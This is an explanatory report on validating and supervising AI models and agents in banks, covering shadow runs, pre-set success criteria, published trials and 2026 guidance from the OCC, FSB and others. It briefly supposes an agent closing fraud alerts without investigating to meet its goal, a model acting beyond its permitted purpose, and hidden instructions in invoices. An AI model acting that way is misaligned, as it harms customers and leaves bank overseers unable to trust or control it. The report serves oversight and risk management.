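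Fraudsters respond to a new model too. During the shadow run they are trying to get past the old rules, because the new model isn't stopping anything. Once the model starts holding large payments to new payees, some will send smaller amounts. If they learned to evade it in half the cases it now catches, it would stop 15 frauds a day, fewer than the 20 that the old rules stop. The model might also drive some fraudsters away from the bank, but the shadow run can't show which effect would be larger.

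The model may also do better in live use than its shadow results suggest. Suppose a thief takes over an account and sends five payments in an hour, and the shadow model flags the second and the fifth. Its recall for these payments is 40 per cent. In live use, the first flag could lead the bank to lock the account, which would stop four of the five payments. The bank should therefore count attacks as well as payments, and estimate how much of each attack an early hold would have prevented.

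A live model also changes the data that the bank uses to evaluate it. Once the model decides which loans to approve, the bank sees repayments only from applicants the model approved, so the selective labels problem returns, with repayment data missing for a different group.

Staff don't adapt to the model during a shadow run because they don't see its output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that hiding a system's output from radiologists eliminated the risk of automation bias during the trial. Such a trial therefore can't measure how much automation bias there would be once staff see the output. A model with 60 per cent recall may lead to better decisions if analysts question its advice, or to worse ones if they stop investigating the payments it doesn't flag.

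### Agents that leave the real path

Once an agentic system proposes an action that the bank didn't take, its run and the real case diverge, and the gap can grow quickly. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed the first action that web-browsing agents had chosen, ran them again and compared the two runs. At the next step, the agents made the same choice in only 28 per cent of pairs. The pages they reached had a word similarity of 0.52, where 1 would mean that both pages used the same words. A single action can therefore change much of what follows, although the figures may not carry over to banks, because browsing a website differs from investigating a payment.

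Even an agent that usually does what staff do will often depart from their actions at some point in a long case. If it has a 90 per cent chance of matching staff at each step, it will match them throughout a ten-step case only about 35 per cent of the time. The cases it matches throughout are likely to be routine, so the bank would have the least real evidence about the difficult ones.

The bank can test more steps on real data by resetting the agent after each one. It gives the agent the actual history so far, records its next proposal, then adds what the bank did and asks again. This measures the quality of the agent's individual decisions, but not how its mistakes would build up over several steps. If its mistakes were independent, an agent that is right on 95 per cent of steps would complete ten in a row correctly only about 60 per cent of the time.

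To see how mistakes build up, the bank needs simulated tools, and it has to check that the simulation responds to the agent's actions. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes that a simulated environment is useless for planning if it produces the same result whatever the agent does, and that most benchmarks don't test for this. The bank could run the same case twice, once with a hold and once with a release. If the supplier's account balance ends up the same both times, the simulator isn't working properly.

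The results should also show how much of each path actually happened. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that use tools, keeps a recorded history up to a chosen point and then tries a different action. It labels each alternative path as executed, validated or estimated. A bank could use similar labels to distinguish estimates of what an agent would have achieved from observed results.

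### Criteria fixed before the run

A shadow run produces enough numbers for almost any model to look good on some of them. If a bank compares a worthless model with its current rules on 20 independent measures, each with a 5 per cent chance of a lucky pass, the model has a 64 per cent chance of passing at least one. Ending the run early because the latest results look good creates a similar problem.

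The bank should therefore write down what counts as success before the model scores its first live case. For the invented bank, the criteria might be:

- a recall of at least 50 per cent, counting frauds reported within 30 days of the payment
- a cost-weighted error at least $10,000 a day below that of the rules, with a wrongful hold costed at $20, and still below it at $100
- no severe errors in 600 randomly chosen holds, using a written definition of "severe"
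- no listed customer group with a wrongful hold rate more than 1.5 times the average

The criteria should also include the date of the final evaluation, so that nobody can end the run as soon as the results suit them. The bank can store the signed document as the first record in the log's hash chain. If the model fails and its developers change it, the count of clean checks restarts at zero.

### The validation file

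The validation file should let someone who wasn't involved in the run check its conclusions. A bank can't assume that readers will know what its "shadow run" involved, because people mean different things by a silent trial. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found wide variation in how medical researchers describe and report silent trials, and no formal guidance on them.

| Part of the file | What it should contain |
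|---|---|
| Purpose | The decision the model is meant to support, and the customers and payments it covers |
| Set-up | Dates, versions, who could see the output, and the tests that showed it stayed closed |
| Criteria | The signed criteria, with any later changes and the reasons for them |
| Data quality | Missing inputs, late scores, gaps in the feed and cases the model wasn't designed for |
| Results | Every measure set out in advance, including failures, with the number of cases and the range of uncertainty |
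| Checked sample | How staff chose and checked the cases, and the upper limit on severe errors |
| Missing outcomes | The range without assumptions, then each estimate with the assumptions behind it |
| Customer groups | Results for each group, and the groups too small to judge |
| Agent paths | Where each path left the real case, and which later results came from a simulator |
| Challenge | The validators' objections and the developers' answers |
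| Open questions | What the run couldn't test, and what kind of trial could |

Some of these items come from medicine. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends a silent evaluation to check for missing data, delays and patients the model doesn't support. It leaves overrides and automation bias to later studies in which clinicians see the output. According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the OCC's framework for examiners mentions records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions, so the file for an agentic system should also point to the full log.

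The file should describe the run's purpose in more detail than is usual, because the purpose limits how the bank can use the results. For example, if nearly all the payments in the run were below $10,000, the file should record that, because the Federal Reserve's guidance recommends considering additional analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original use.

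## Trials and deployments that have been reported

Public accounts of banks' AI trials rarely include as much detail as a good validation file. They often describe a model as "live" or "deployed" without making clear whether staff saw its output or whether it could act on a payment. The most detailed figures come from a simulation and a test on old data, while reports on the largest deployments mostly give the number of users.

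### A simulated cash manager

A bank that settles large payments at the central bank needs enough money there throughout the day. Its cash manager decides how much to set aside in the morning and which payments to send first. Setting money aside is costly because the bank has to pledge collateral. Aldasoro and Desai (2025) gave these decisions to o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model, in a simulation. They typed invented situations into ChatGPT, and no money could move. Their working paper, *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, comes from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks.

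In the first situation, the bank has $10 available and two $1 payments waiting, and an urgent $10 payment may arise in the next period. The model delayed both small payments in all ten runs, which shows that its choice was consistent but doesn't establish that it was correct.

When the researchers lowered the chance of the urgent payment to 1 per cent, the model still delayed the small payments every time. At 0.1 per cent it did so in seven runs out of ten. The researchers see this as a clear precautionary motive, but whether the caution is sensible depends on costs the prompt didn't specify. At 0.1 per cent, waiting makes sense only if delaying the urgent payment would cost more than 1,000 times as much as delaying the two small ones.

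In the second situation, the model was consistent but chose badly. The bank has $10, with payments of $1 and $2 waiting. It has a 90 per cent chance of receiving $2 in the same period, and a 50 per cent chance of having to pay an urgent $10 in the next. In nine runs out of ten, the model sent the $1 payment and held the $2 one. Whichever payment it sends, the bank can cover the urgent $10 if the incoming $2 arrives and can't if it doesn't. Sending the $2 payment would therefore have cleared twice as much money at the same risk. Aldasoro and Desai acknowledge that the model's choice was not fully optimal.

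In the third situation, the bank must set money aside in advance at a cost of 1.5 per cent. It has $5 to pay in the first period and a 90 per cent chance of an urgent $10 payment in the second. In each period, it has a 99 per cent chance of receiving $5. The model set aside $5 in eight of ten runs and more in the others. Setting aside $5 is a good choice because it costs 7.5 cents and covers both outgoing payments if both incoming payments arrive. If the bank set aside nothing and the urgent payment arose, delays and later borrowing would cost more than 12.5 cents.

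The model's reasoning was worse than its answer. According to the summary that ChatGPT displayed, the chance of having to borrow later was 0.045 per cent, apparently because the model assumed that both incoming payments would have to fail. But one failure is enough to leave the bank short, so the chance is

*0.9 × (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 1.8 per cent*,

or 40 times higher. A reviewer who looked only at the recommendation would have approved it and missed an error that could matter with different amounts.

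The researchers also had ChatGPT's agent mode fill in an online form with similar questions. Some questions described suspicious instructions, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who usually sends between $1 million and $5 million. The agent tended to ask for a person's help with these. Aldasoro and Desai call this working as an "operator", a system that carries out set tasks without a person starting each one. The test was still a simulation, because the agent only ticked boxes on a form.

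The paper concludes that general-purpose models could automate routine cash management. Its experiments support little more than a shadow run, because they didn't compare the models with human cash managers or with the rule-based software that already handles simple payment decisions. They also left out the behaviour of other banks, which may delay payments while waiting for incoming money.

### Predicting which clients will move money

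The Royal Bank of Canada model that predicts which clients will move money elsewhere is closer to a working bank, because it uses real clients' records. Chopra and colleagues designed it for advisory use, but the results they published come from a backtest. They trained the model on data from January to March 2025 and tested it on July to September, with a gap to keep outcomes from the training period out of the test. Each case in the test is one client in one month:

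| | Model predicted a transfer | Model predicted no transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Client moved money within 90 days | 5,924 | 1,969 |
| Client did not | 935 | 140,791 |

The model was right in 98.1 per cent of cases, compared with 94.7 per cent for always predicting that nobody would move money. Its precision was about 86 per cent and its recall 75 per cent.

These are the bank's own figures, and they include no comparison with whatever its teams used before. The model relied most on how many outside institutions a client had sent money to over the previous three and six months, so a simple list of clients who had recently sent money to several institutions might have included many of the same people.

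The model was much weaker at predicting amounts. Of the 941 cases in which clients moved $12,500 or more, it put only 39 per cent in the right band. The system ranks clients by the probability of a transfer multiplied by the predicted amount, so some of the clients with the most money at stake will appear too far down the list. The researchers also didn't check whether the probabilities were well calibrated.

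The model was 92 per cent accurate at identifying the type of account the money would leave. But about 91 per cent of the training cases involved chequing accounts, so a program that always answered "chequing" might have done almost as well.

It isn't clear whether staff were already using the system when the paper appeared. Chopra and colleagues describe teams using the predictions, but they also list monitoring for changes in the data and a way to roll back the model as things to add for production. They had no data from a controlled trial of contacting clients, so they couldn't tell whether a call persuades anyone to keep their money at the bank. The bank could find out by contacting a random half of the clients on the list and comparing the two groups.

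### Singapore's case studies

In March 2026, Project MindForge, an industry project led by the Monetary Authority of Singapore, released a toolkit for managing AI risks. The toolkit includes 23 pages of case studies from the banks DBS and Julius Baer, the insurer Prudential and an unnamed investment firm, according to Yeo's *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions* (2026).

Yeo describes CodeBuddy, a generative AI assistant that helps programmers at DBS write code. DBS introduced it in phases, with human oversight and strict controls on data. This appears to be advisory use, because the programmers remain responsible for the code.

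CodeBuddy doesn't assess payments or loans, so it is not a decision model, but it could still affect the ledger. If a programmer accepts a faulty suggestion for the code that checks payment limits, the fault can affect every payment that code checks. To measure the tool's effect, DBS would need to count the faults in code written with and without it. Yeo's report gives no such counts and deals mainly with governance, including a central repository of all the bank's AI models and the accountability of senior managers and the board.

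### Assistants at large American banks

*Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (Sisodia, 2026) collects figures that several American banks have published on assistants many of their employees use. JPMorganChase gave 200,000 employees access to LLM Suite, which helps with drafting and generating ideas, within eight months of its release in 2024. Morgan Stanley has assistants that search the firm's research, and another that uses a client meeting to produce notes, a record for the client database and a follow-up email that the adviser can edit. Bank of America reports that more than 90 per cent of its employees use its internal assistant, and that customers have had more than three billion interactions with Erica, its public assistant.

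The employee tools are mostly advisory, or "assist" in Han's terms. It is better to classify each output separately than the tool as a whole. Morgan Stanley's tool, for example, drafts a follow-up email and saves a note to the client database. The adviser can correct the email before sending it, but a wrong note could influence later decisions if nobody reads it first.

All these figures come from the banks and measure use rather than accuracy, so the three billion interactions could include any number of wrong answers. Sisodia accepts the banks' publications as evidence of what the banks deployed, but not as independent evidence that the systems made staff more productive.

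Bank of America reports one change from its earlier process, a large fall in calls to its IT help desk. The assistant may be solving employees' problems, or some employees may be giving up before calling. The bank could distinguish the two by checking whether a sample of employees who asked the assistant for help had their problems solved.

### The British regulator's live tests

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has been helping firms test AI under real conditions since 2025 through its AI Live Testing scheme. The first group included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. According to the FCA's *FCA announces second cohort for AI Live Testing* (2026), eight more firms began testing in April 2026, including Barclays, UBS and the credit agency Experian. Their projects include detecting money laundering, checking customers' identities, explaining credit scores to consumers and having AI agents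 make payments.

The FCA did not specify in its announcement whether "live testing" means limited execution, as the term suggests. It could cover both a silent shadow run of an anti-money-laundering model and an agent that sends real payments. The FCA also didn't match projects to firms, so outsiders can't tell whether Barclays is testing agentic payments or something with much less power.

An evaluation report with the results is due in the first quarter of 2027. The FCA published examples of good and poor practice in October 2026. They draw partly on the live tests and include 20 brief case studies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026).

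The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* describes a firm that used AI to improve its replies to complaints. Before using the new wording, the firm tested it against the old wording with a sample of consumers, who found the new version clearer. Clarity is only part of a reply's quality, since a clear letter can still reject a valid complaint.

The FCA also found that some firms had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving their uses of AI, which left gaps in their documentation. Those firms would have trouble publishing a useful account of a trial.

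Further British evidence will probably also come through the FCA. Most firms at discussions in late 2025 thought the FCA's schemes were enough and saw no case for a separate test environment at the Bank of England, according to the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026).

### How many firms let agents act

The Bank of England and the FCA published the newest British survey figures on autonomous use on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full survey, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Of those 105, 80 per cent had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out.

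Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that only 2 per cent of respondents had deployed agents with broad autonomy, or about two firms if the figure refers to the 105 full responses. Including planned deployments, fewer than 10 per cent expected agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or initiate payments.

The 2024 survey also reported a figure of 2 per cent, but this was the share of AI uses that were fully autonomous, not the share of firms. A firm with one fully autonomous system among its 50 AI systems would have added one autonomous use out of 50 to the 2024 data, but a count of firms would include it as one firm with an autonomous system. We therefore can't tell whether autonomy has grown by comparing the two figures.

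The 2026 figure also excludes models that have execution rights but aren't agents, such as statistical scorers that automatically hold suspicious card payments. In 2024, 55 per cent of reported uses involved some automated decision-making. The share of firms that let some kind of model act is therefore probably well above 2 per cent.

Firms chose whether to take part and described their own systems, which may have made the answers more flattering. The ten largest respondents accounted for 43 per cent of all reported AI systems, so the survey reflects large firms better than small ones. Some firms may not know exactly what their software can do. Only 24 per cent claimed a deep understanding of the AI systems they get from suppliers, and 81 per cent relied mainly on suppliers' assurances about safety, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on a *Financial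 Times* report.

The same article names JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among firms that don't let AI decide trades by itself. The claim presumably refers to newer systems such as agents, because financial firms have used trading algorithms for decades. It describes the firms' policies and doesn't show how closely traders follow a model's advice.

### Failed trials and missing error rates

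An outsider judging a trial needs the error rates of both the model and the existing process on the same cases, and an account of who could see or act on the output. Chopra and colleagues report the model's errors but not those of an existing process. The American banks' figures in Sisodia's review include neither error rate. Monzo's shadow run on support chats came closer to providing this information, because it compared the model's choices with those of staff.

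Failed trials are especially hard to find. A bank has little reason to announce that it dropped a fraud model after a year of work, and publishing the frauds the model missed could help criminals. This can badly distort the public record. Suppose 20 banks test similar models. Five do better than the old rules, ten do about as well and five do worse. If only the five successful banks publish, readers see five successes out of five, when the true rate is one in four.

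Other researchers can find some mistakes in academic papers by trying to repeat the work. Sisodia left out a widely discussed University of Chicago paper on how well a language model analyses financial statements, because it had been withdrawn after a co-author reported inconsistencies in replicating its results. Outsiders can't repeat a bank's trial without its customer data.

The FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. The regulator may learn more about systems that act, but the reports won't necessarily become public. The change may also miss failed shadow runs, because a model that recommends thousands of wrong holds in shadow mode causes no incident. The evaluation of AI Live Testing could provide some of this missing information if the FCA includes the tests that firms stopped early and explains why they stopped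 them.

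## What supervisors look for

Supervisors can see what banks don't publish, including failed trials. In 2026, several authorities issued texts that indicate what they may ask about a model that advises staff or acts by itself. None of the American or international texts requires a bank to run a model in shadow before letting it act. These texts create no legal duties of their own, but a bank that ignores them may still have trouble with its supervisor.

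| Text | Date | Whom it addresses | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance on model risk | 17 April 2026 | Banks, mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets | Not enforceable |
| Singapore's guidelines on AI risk | 7 October 2026 | Financial firms in Singapore | Not law, but the supervisor may consider how well a firm follows them |
| The Financial Stability Board's sound practices | 15 October 2026 | Banks and other financial firms worldwide | Not binding |
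| The OCC's framework on AI | 4 November 2026 | The OCC's own examiners | Sets no expectations for banks |

### Models under the April 2026 guidance

The Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC issued the April guidance to replace the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. The new guidance is SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. It applies to the invented bank's fraud model, which is a statistical scorer. The OCC also withdrew a 2021 statement on models used to detect money laundering, which leaves those models under the same general principles.

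How much checking a model needs depends on its materiality, which takes the model's purpose into account. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, a bank could classify a model as immaterial and then do little more than list it and monitor its performance. It makes more sense to rate a silent shadow model by its intended use than by its present use, because the bank is running it in order to depend on it later. No business decision depends on the model during the shadow run, so a bank that rates it by its present use could classify it as immaterial and reach the end of the run without anyone having checked its design.

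The agencies also changed their description of effective challenge, the critical review that validators provide. Orrick notes that the agencies based it on "incentives, competence, and influence" in their 2011 guidance and now ask for expertise, independence and standing. Independence covers part of what the agencies meant by incentives, but a validator who is independent of the developers can still have little to gain from finding a fault, particularly if senior managers are keen to launch the model.

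The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory guidance on model risk management* recommends assessing models together as well as individually, because several may rely on the same data or assumptions. Suppose a bank's new model and its old rules both use the same feed to count a customer's recent payments. If the feed drops half a day of payments, both may miss the same frauds, and their agreement will be falsely reassuring.

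The April guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI, so it can cover one part of a system and not another. For example, it covers a fraud scorer but not an agent that reads the score and decides whom to call. The American Bankers Association welcomed the guidance, but *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, raised concerns. It agreed that rules written for predictable statistical models suit language models badly, but warned of the danger in removing them without a replacement and predicted that examiners would keep asking about these systems anyway.

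According to the same piece, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule despite being called guidance. That conclusion concerned the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn agencies' rules, and doesn't settle what a bank must do.

In April the agencies also said they would soon ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The OCC's list of bulletins included no such request as of mid-November 2026, though the agencies could have published one in another form.

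### The OCC's framework for its examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued as Bulletin 2026-54, fills part of the gap. The title uses the government's term for AI, which was introduced by an executive order. The term does not indicate how capable a system is, and the framework covers an office drafting tool as well as an agent that sends payments. The OCC discloses in a footnote that it prepared the document with the help of AI and that a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

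The OCC's framework is a resource for examiners. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. The framework covers national banks, federal savings associations, and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). US state-chartered banks have other supervisors, whose national association released its own AI framework in September 2026.

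The OCC groups 16 components under six pillars, with two components appearing twice:

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may carry out | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What follows if an output or action is unfit for its purpose | Risk classification |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human review, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity |
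| Oversight | Who monitors the system and answers for it | Governance, human review, performance monitoring, reporting |
| Resilience | How the bank contains and recovers from failures | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Testing, documentation, suppliers, internal audit |

Most of the things supervisors look for are familiar parts of a bank examination. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. If an agent wrongly refuses loans, the examiner treats it as a credit or compliance problem that AI contributed to.

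Examiners can issue a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), a formal finding that a bank has to address. The OCC and the FDIC narrowed the grounds for these findings on 2 November 2026, two days before the framework came out. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026), an MRA now needs a violation of banking or related law, or an imprudent practice that meets the rule's criteria for material financial risk. The possibility of a future violation isn't enough, though a practice can meet the financial criteria before it causes any loss.

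Suppose analysts at a national bank approve every recommendation from an AI agent with one click. An examiner can raise this as a concern, but she can't issue a matter requiring attention (MRA) just because the review falls short of what the OCC's framework describes. She would have to show, for example, that this practice had led to unlawful refusals or exposed the bank to material losses.

### How the texts rate risk

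The OCC's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible harm from a system's failure or misuse increases. A bank may classify a use by its consequences, how much agency the bank has given the system, and how much human oversight there is, all of which matter more than technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

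If a short script pays every invoice below $5,000, anyone who can submit invoices can draw money out through it. A drafting model, by contrast, does harm only if its output misleads a reader. The April guidance doesn't count such a script as a "model", so a bank that looks for dangerous automation only in its model inventory could miss it.

The OCC illustrates its approach with four tiers, which Crowell & Moring set out:

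| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly and at least partly by itself, with a high impact that is hard or impossible to reverse | Autonomous payment agent, real-time credit decisions, release of fraud holds |
| 2: High | Acts directly while a person monitors it, or carries a lot of weight in decisions | AI-assisted underwriting, closing money-laundering alerts, messages an agent sends to customers |
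| 3: Moderate | Supports decisions that a person must approve, with reversible effects and limited sensitive data | Summaries for internal credit memos, research help |
| 4: Low | Takes no direct action, sees no customer or financial data and stays under full human control | General questions from employees, office tools |

The tiers are illustrations. The OCC attaches no scoring formula to them and assigns no fixed set of controls to each.

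Advisory use can fall in either Tier 2 or Tier 3, depending on how much weight the advice carries. An agent that summarises a company's payment history for a fraud analyst looks like Tier 3. If it also recommends a hold and the analyst nearly always agrees, it is closer to the "high-weight decision support" of Tier 2. The system's permissions are the same in both cases, so the bank needs evidence of how staff use the output to choose the tier, which a technical diagram can't provide.

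A silent shadow run doesn't fit any tier well. The model takes no action and supports no decision, which suggests Tier 4, but it processes customers' payment data, which Tier 4 rules out. A bank could reasonably give the run two ratings, one for the data the model exposes now and one for the decisions it is meant to make later.

The OCC lists releasing fraud holds in Tier 1 but not placing them, so a system that can only place holds might belong in Tier 2. The number of holds should matter too. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), another law firm's summary, includes operating volume among the factors that may determine how closely people should be involved.

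The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026, with phased compliance dates. They are separate from the MindForge toolkit. Departing from an MAS guideline is not an offence, but MAS may consider it when assessing a firm's risk. In its November 2025 draft, MAS proposed rating each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it.

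Reliance is a useful measure for advisory models because it can change while the software stays the same. If a model's recommendations change loan officers' decisions in 2 per cent of cases in March and 20 per cent in September, the bank is relying on the model much more, and the March rating is probably out of date.

### The FSB's sound practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) published a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* in June 2026 and the final report on 15 October. The FSB has no power over individual banks, so these practices affect a bank mainly if its own supervisor adopts them or uses them as a reference.

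Four of the 12 practices concern firm-wide governance, and eight cover each use of AI from inception to retirement, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). Under these practices, firms assess how material and risky each use is, at the start and again later, and choose technology that suits the purpose. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) adds that firms should match human oversight to a system's autonomy, complexity and explainability as well as its risk.

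The FSB strengthened its advice on agents between the draft and the final report. It now considers more intensive human oversight critical for higher-risk uses and asks firms to define clearly when an agent must seek approval, according to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, a Reuters story published by CNA.

The FSB also removed a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees". Its final report instead warns that agents don't reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This is an improvement, because a manager who thinks of an agent as an employee may give it more freedom after a few months of good work. Good work on routine cases gives little protection against an agent misreading its goal later. For example, an agent told to reduce the number of open alerts could handle hundreds well, then start closing them without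 investigating because that also meets the goal.

PYMNTS reports that the FSB also warns about the risks of not adopting AI, including reduced competitiveness and a weaker ability to detect and manage cyber threats. A bank that leaves a good fraud model in shadow for years is therefore taking a risk, even though the model can't harm anyone.

### Architecture

The OCC says good design starts with a written purpose. Before deploying a system, and again after a material change, a bank may record what the system is for, what it isn't for, who may use it and which data it may access. The OCC suggests stating these limits in terms the bank can test. The law firm Mayer Brown quotes much of the framework's design component in *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

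For the invented bank's shadow run, a testable statement might be that the model reads copied payment data, writes only to its own log and has no login that the payment system accepts. A tester can check each part and answer yes or no. "The model supports fraud prevention" would be too vague to test, because almost any action could count as support.

The OCC also suggests that examiners may treat any activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable. Suppose the shadow model is mistakenly given permission to hold payments and holds one that turns out to be fraudulent, saving the bank $2,000. An examiner could still object, because the same permission would have let the model hold a legitimate payroll. This approach is sensible because a bank that excuses unauthorised actions when they turn out well will find such faults only after something goes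 wrong.

For a system that acts, the purpose statement may separate what the system can do alone from what needs review or approval. The FSB's triggers make the same distinction, and the FSB lets each bank choose its own. For example, a bank might require approval for any payment above $10,000 or to a new payee.

The harder design question is which software checks whether a payment needs approval. If the agent decides whether a payee is new, it could mistake a new payee for a known one and skip the approval that would have caught the error. A separate program that looks up the payee in the bank's records avoids this problem, and would also be harder to fool with instructions hidden in an invoice.

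An agent's powers may also change after approval. According to PYMNTS, the FSB notes that new tools or prompts may change what an agent does and can do. A new prompt may not require changes to permissions or code, so a bank that reviews only those changes could miss it.

The OCC gives general coding help from an AI assistant as an example of Tier 4, but it puts help with changes to internal code or data access in Tier 2. Crowell & Moring conclude that a bank should classify a coding assistant by its permissions and its possible effect on live systems, regardless of its label. They also cite New York's financial regulator, which in May 2026 mentioned extra testing and human oversight of AI-written code before it goes live.

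The OCC distinguishes agents that a bank's suppliers provide from those that customers bring. Banks can't test or update a customer's agent, so Crowell & Moring advises them to work out how to recognise these agents, limit their transactions and cut off their access. The firm adds that giving an agent access to an account doesn't by itself settle whether the customer authorised a disputed transfer.

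### Human review

According to the National Law Review's account of the OCC's framework, a reviewer whom the bank relies on should have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to evaluate, reject, change or stop what the system does. A reviewer can have some of these and lack others. The invented bank's lone reviewer may have the expertise and authority she needs, but with 58 seconds for each recommended hold, she lacks the capacity to examine the file properly. An investigator who sees only the evidence an agent has chosen for her may have plenty of time but lack information.

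The FSB's draft used a similar test but added incentive. Shankar S, who responded to the consultation as an individual, quotes its wording as "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". If a bank pays analysts by the number of alerts they clear, each override takes time and may lower their pay, so even a skilled analyst with full authority might do very little review.

Shankar objects that the FSB never says how much oversight is enough. The FSB contrasts meaningful oversight with a box-ticking exercise, but a firm can adopt practices from the FSB's list without showing that oversight worked when the system made a particular decision. He also notes that, in the draft, the FSB treats reliance on an AI system as a factor to score in a risk assessment and doesn't ask the firm to show that its reliance is justified.

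It is fair to criticise the OCC and FSB texts for not giving a catch rate by which to judge reviewers. If a bank's reviewers catch 140 of 200 planted errors, the texts offer no benchmark for that 70 per cent, even though 60 errors got through. But a universal threshold would be hard to defend, because a 30 per cent miss rate may be tolerable for errors in internal summaries and alarming for wrongly released wires. A supervisor could instead ask each bank to set a threshold for each use before it starts measuring, and to explain what it will do if staff fall below it.

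The FSB recognised in its draft that continuous human monitoring becomes impractical at large scale. Certavixx Technologies, whose warning about decaying oversight came from the same consultation, argues that the decay starts before a system reaches that scale, while the bank still appears to have enough staff. If that is right, headcount is poor evidence of oversight, and an examiner would learn more from the planted errors.

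### Evidence

The OCC expects the rigour of testing to depend on how a model is used. For generative and agentic systems, the National Law Review mentions tests for false statements, hostile inputs and different responses to similar prompts.

A shadow run provides only some of this evidence. Live payments show how the model handles ordinary cases, including messy data that a developer would not think to invent. But a 60-day run may include no hostile inputs, such as an invoice with a hidden instruction, so the bank has to add these itself on a separate test system. It can also submit the same case in slightly different words and count how often the recommendation changes.

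Morrison Foerster report that monitoring may cover rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance. A model that holds the right payments for 59 days and stops every payroll on the 60th would still perform well on average. The OCC does not prescribe how many checks a bank should make for such events. A bank that has found no severe errors in 600 checked holds should therefore also report the upper limit on the rate of severe errors, 0.5 per cent, so that an examiner can judge whether it is low enough for the model's use.

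The FSB asks for testing and continued monitoring in proportion to the risk. According to InfoCom, the FSB also suggests, where appropriate and feasible, choosing a more explainable system or adding other controls to make up for a less explainable one. For credit, a bank might compare a simple scorecard with a language model in the same shadow run. If the language model is only slightly more accurate, the scorecard may be the better choice, because an officer can see which facts lowered the score.

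Banks have to record what people did as well as what the model did. Crowell & Moring advise banks to keep evidence of approvals and interventions, and to consider whether they can compare a system's logged actions with its permitted actions. That comparison is simple if the purpose statement lists the permitted tools. A program can check the agent's log every night and report any request for a tool that isn't on the list, including blocked requests.

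### Governance

The FSB says the board and senior management should make sure that a firm's use of AI fits its business and the risk it is willing to take. The OCC describes similar responsibilities for directors and adds that each important use may have a named owner. Mayer Brown lists what a bank's inventory could record, including each system's owner, provider, permissions, monitoring and deployment status. For a shadow model, deployment status is the most important entry, because the model's name and code may stay the same when staff start using its scores.

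The OCC's texts are slightly confusing about whether banks need a separate risk appetite (the amount of risk a board is prepared to accept) for AI. The agency states that banks don't have to define one, while Morrison Foerster reports that the board and senior management "may establish" one. The two statements are consistent if a separate risk appetite is optional. A board could simply state how much it is willing to lose through wrongly released payments, whether a person or an agent releases them.

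Certavixx raises a more difficult problem with accountability. Different departments deal with model risk, cybersecurity, data, customer conduct and suppliers, so each reviews only part of an agent and nobody is accountable for all the power the bank has delegated to it. For an agent that releases fraud holds, validators might correctly approve its scores, the security team its login and the purchasing team its contract, without anyone asking whether the agent should be releasing holds.

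The company proposes assessing the whole system that decides and acts, instead of the model inside it. It sells technology in this area, so the proposal suits its business, but the argument is sound. A single owner who must sign off on the agent's power to release holds would have to consider how the scores, login and contract work together.

Outside suppliers make the ownership problem worse. The OCC encourages banks to consider whether they can see what a supplier's agents are doing, whether the supplier must tell them about material changes, and whether they may test or stop the system. The law firm Mayer Brown suggests, though the OCC does not require, writing the purpose statement into the contract. The contract could then allow a supplier's customer-service agent to answer questions about an account but not to waive fees.

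Supervisors may issue more guidance on suppliers. The OCC's list of bulletins shows proposed guidance on third-party risk dated 11 September 2026, and an extension of the comment period dated 13 November. The OCC also published a joint statement on 11 September on supervising the companies that provide core banking services to small banks. A small bank may depend on one of these companies, such as FIS, for both its ledger and its AI.

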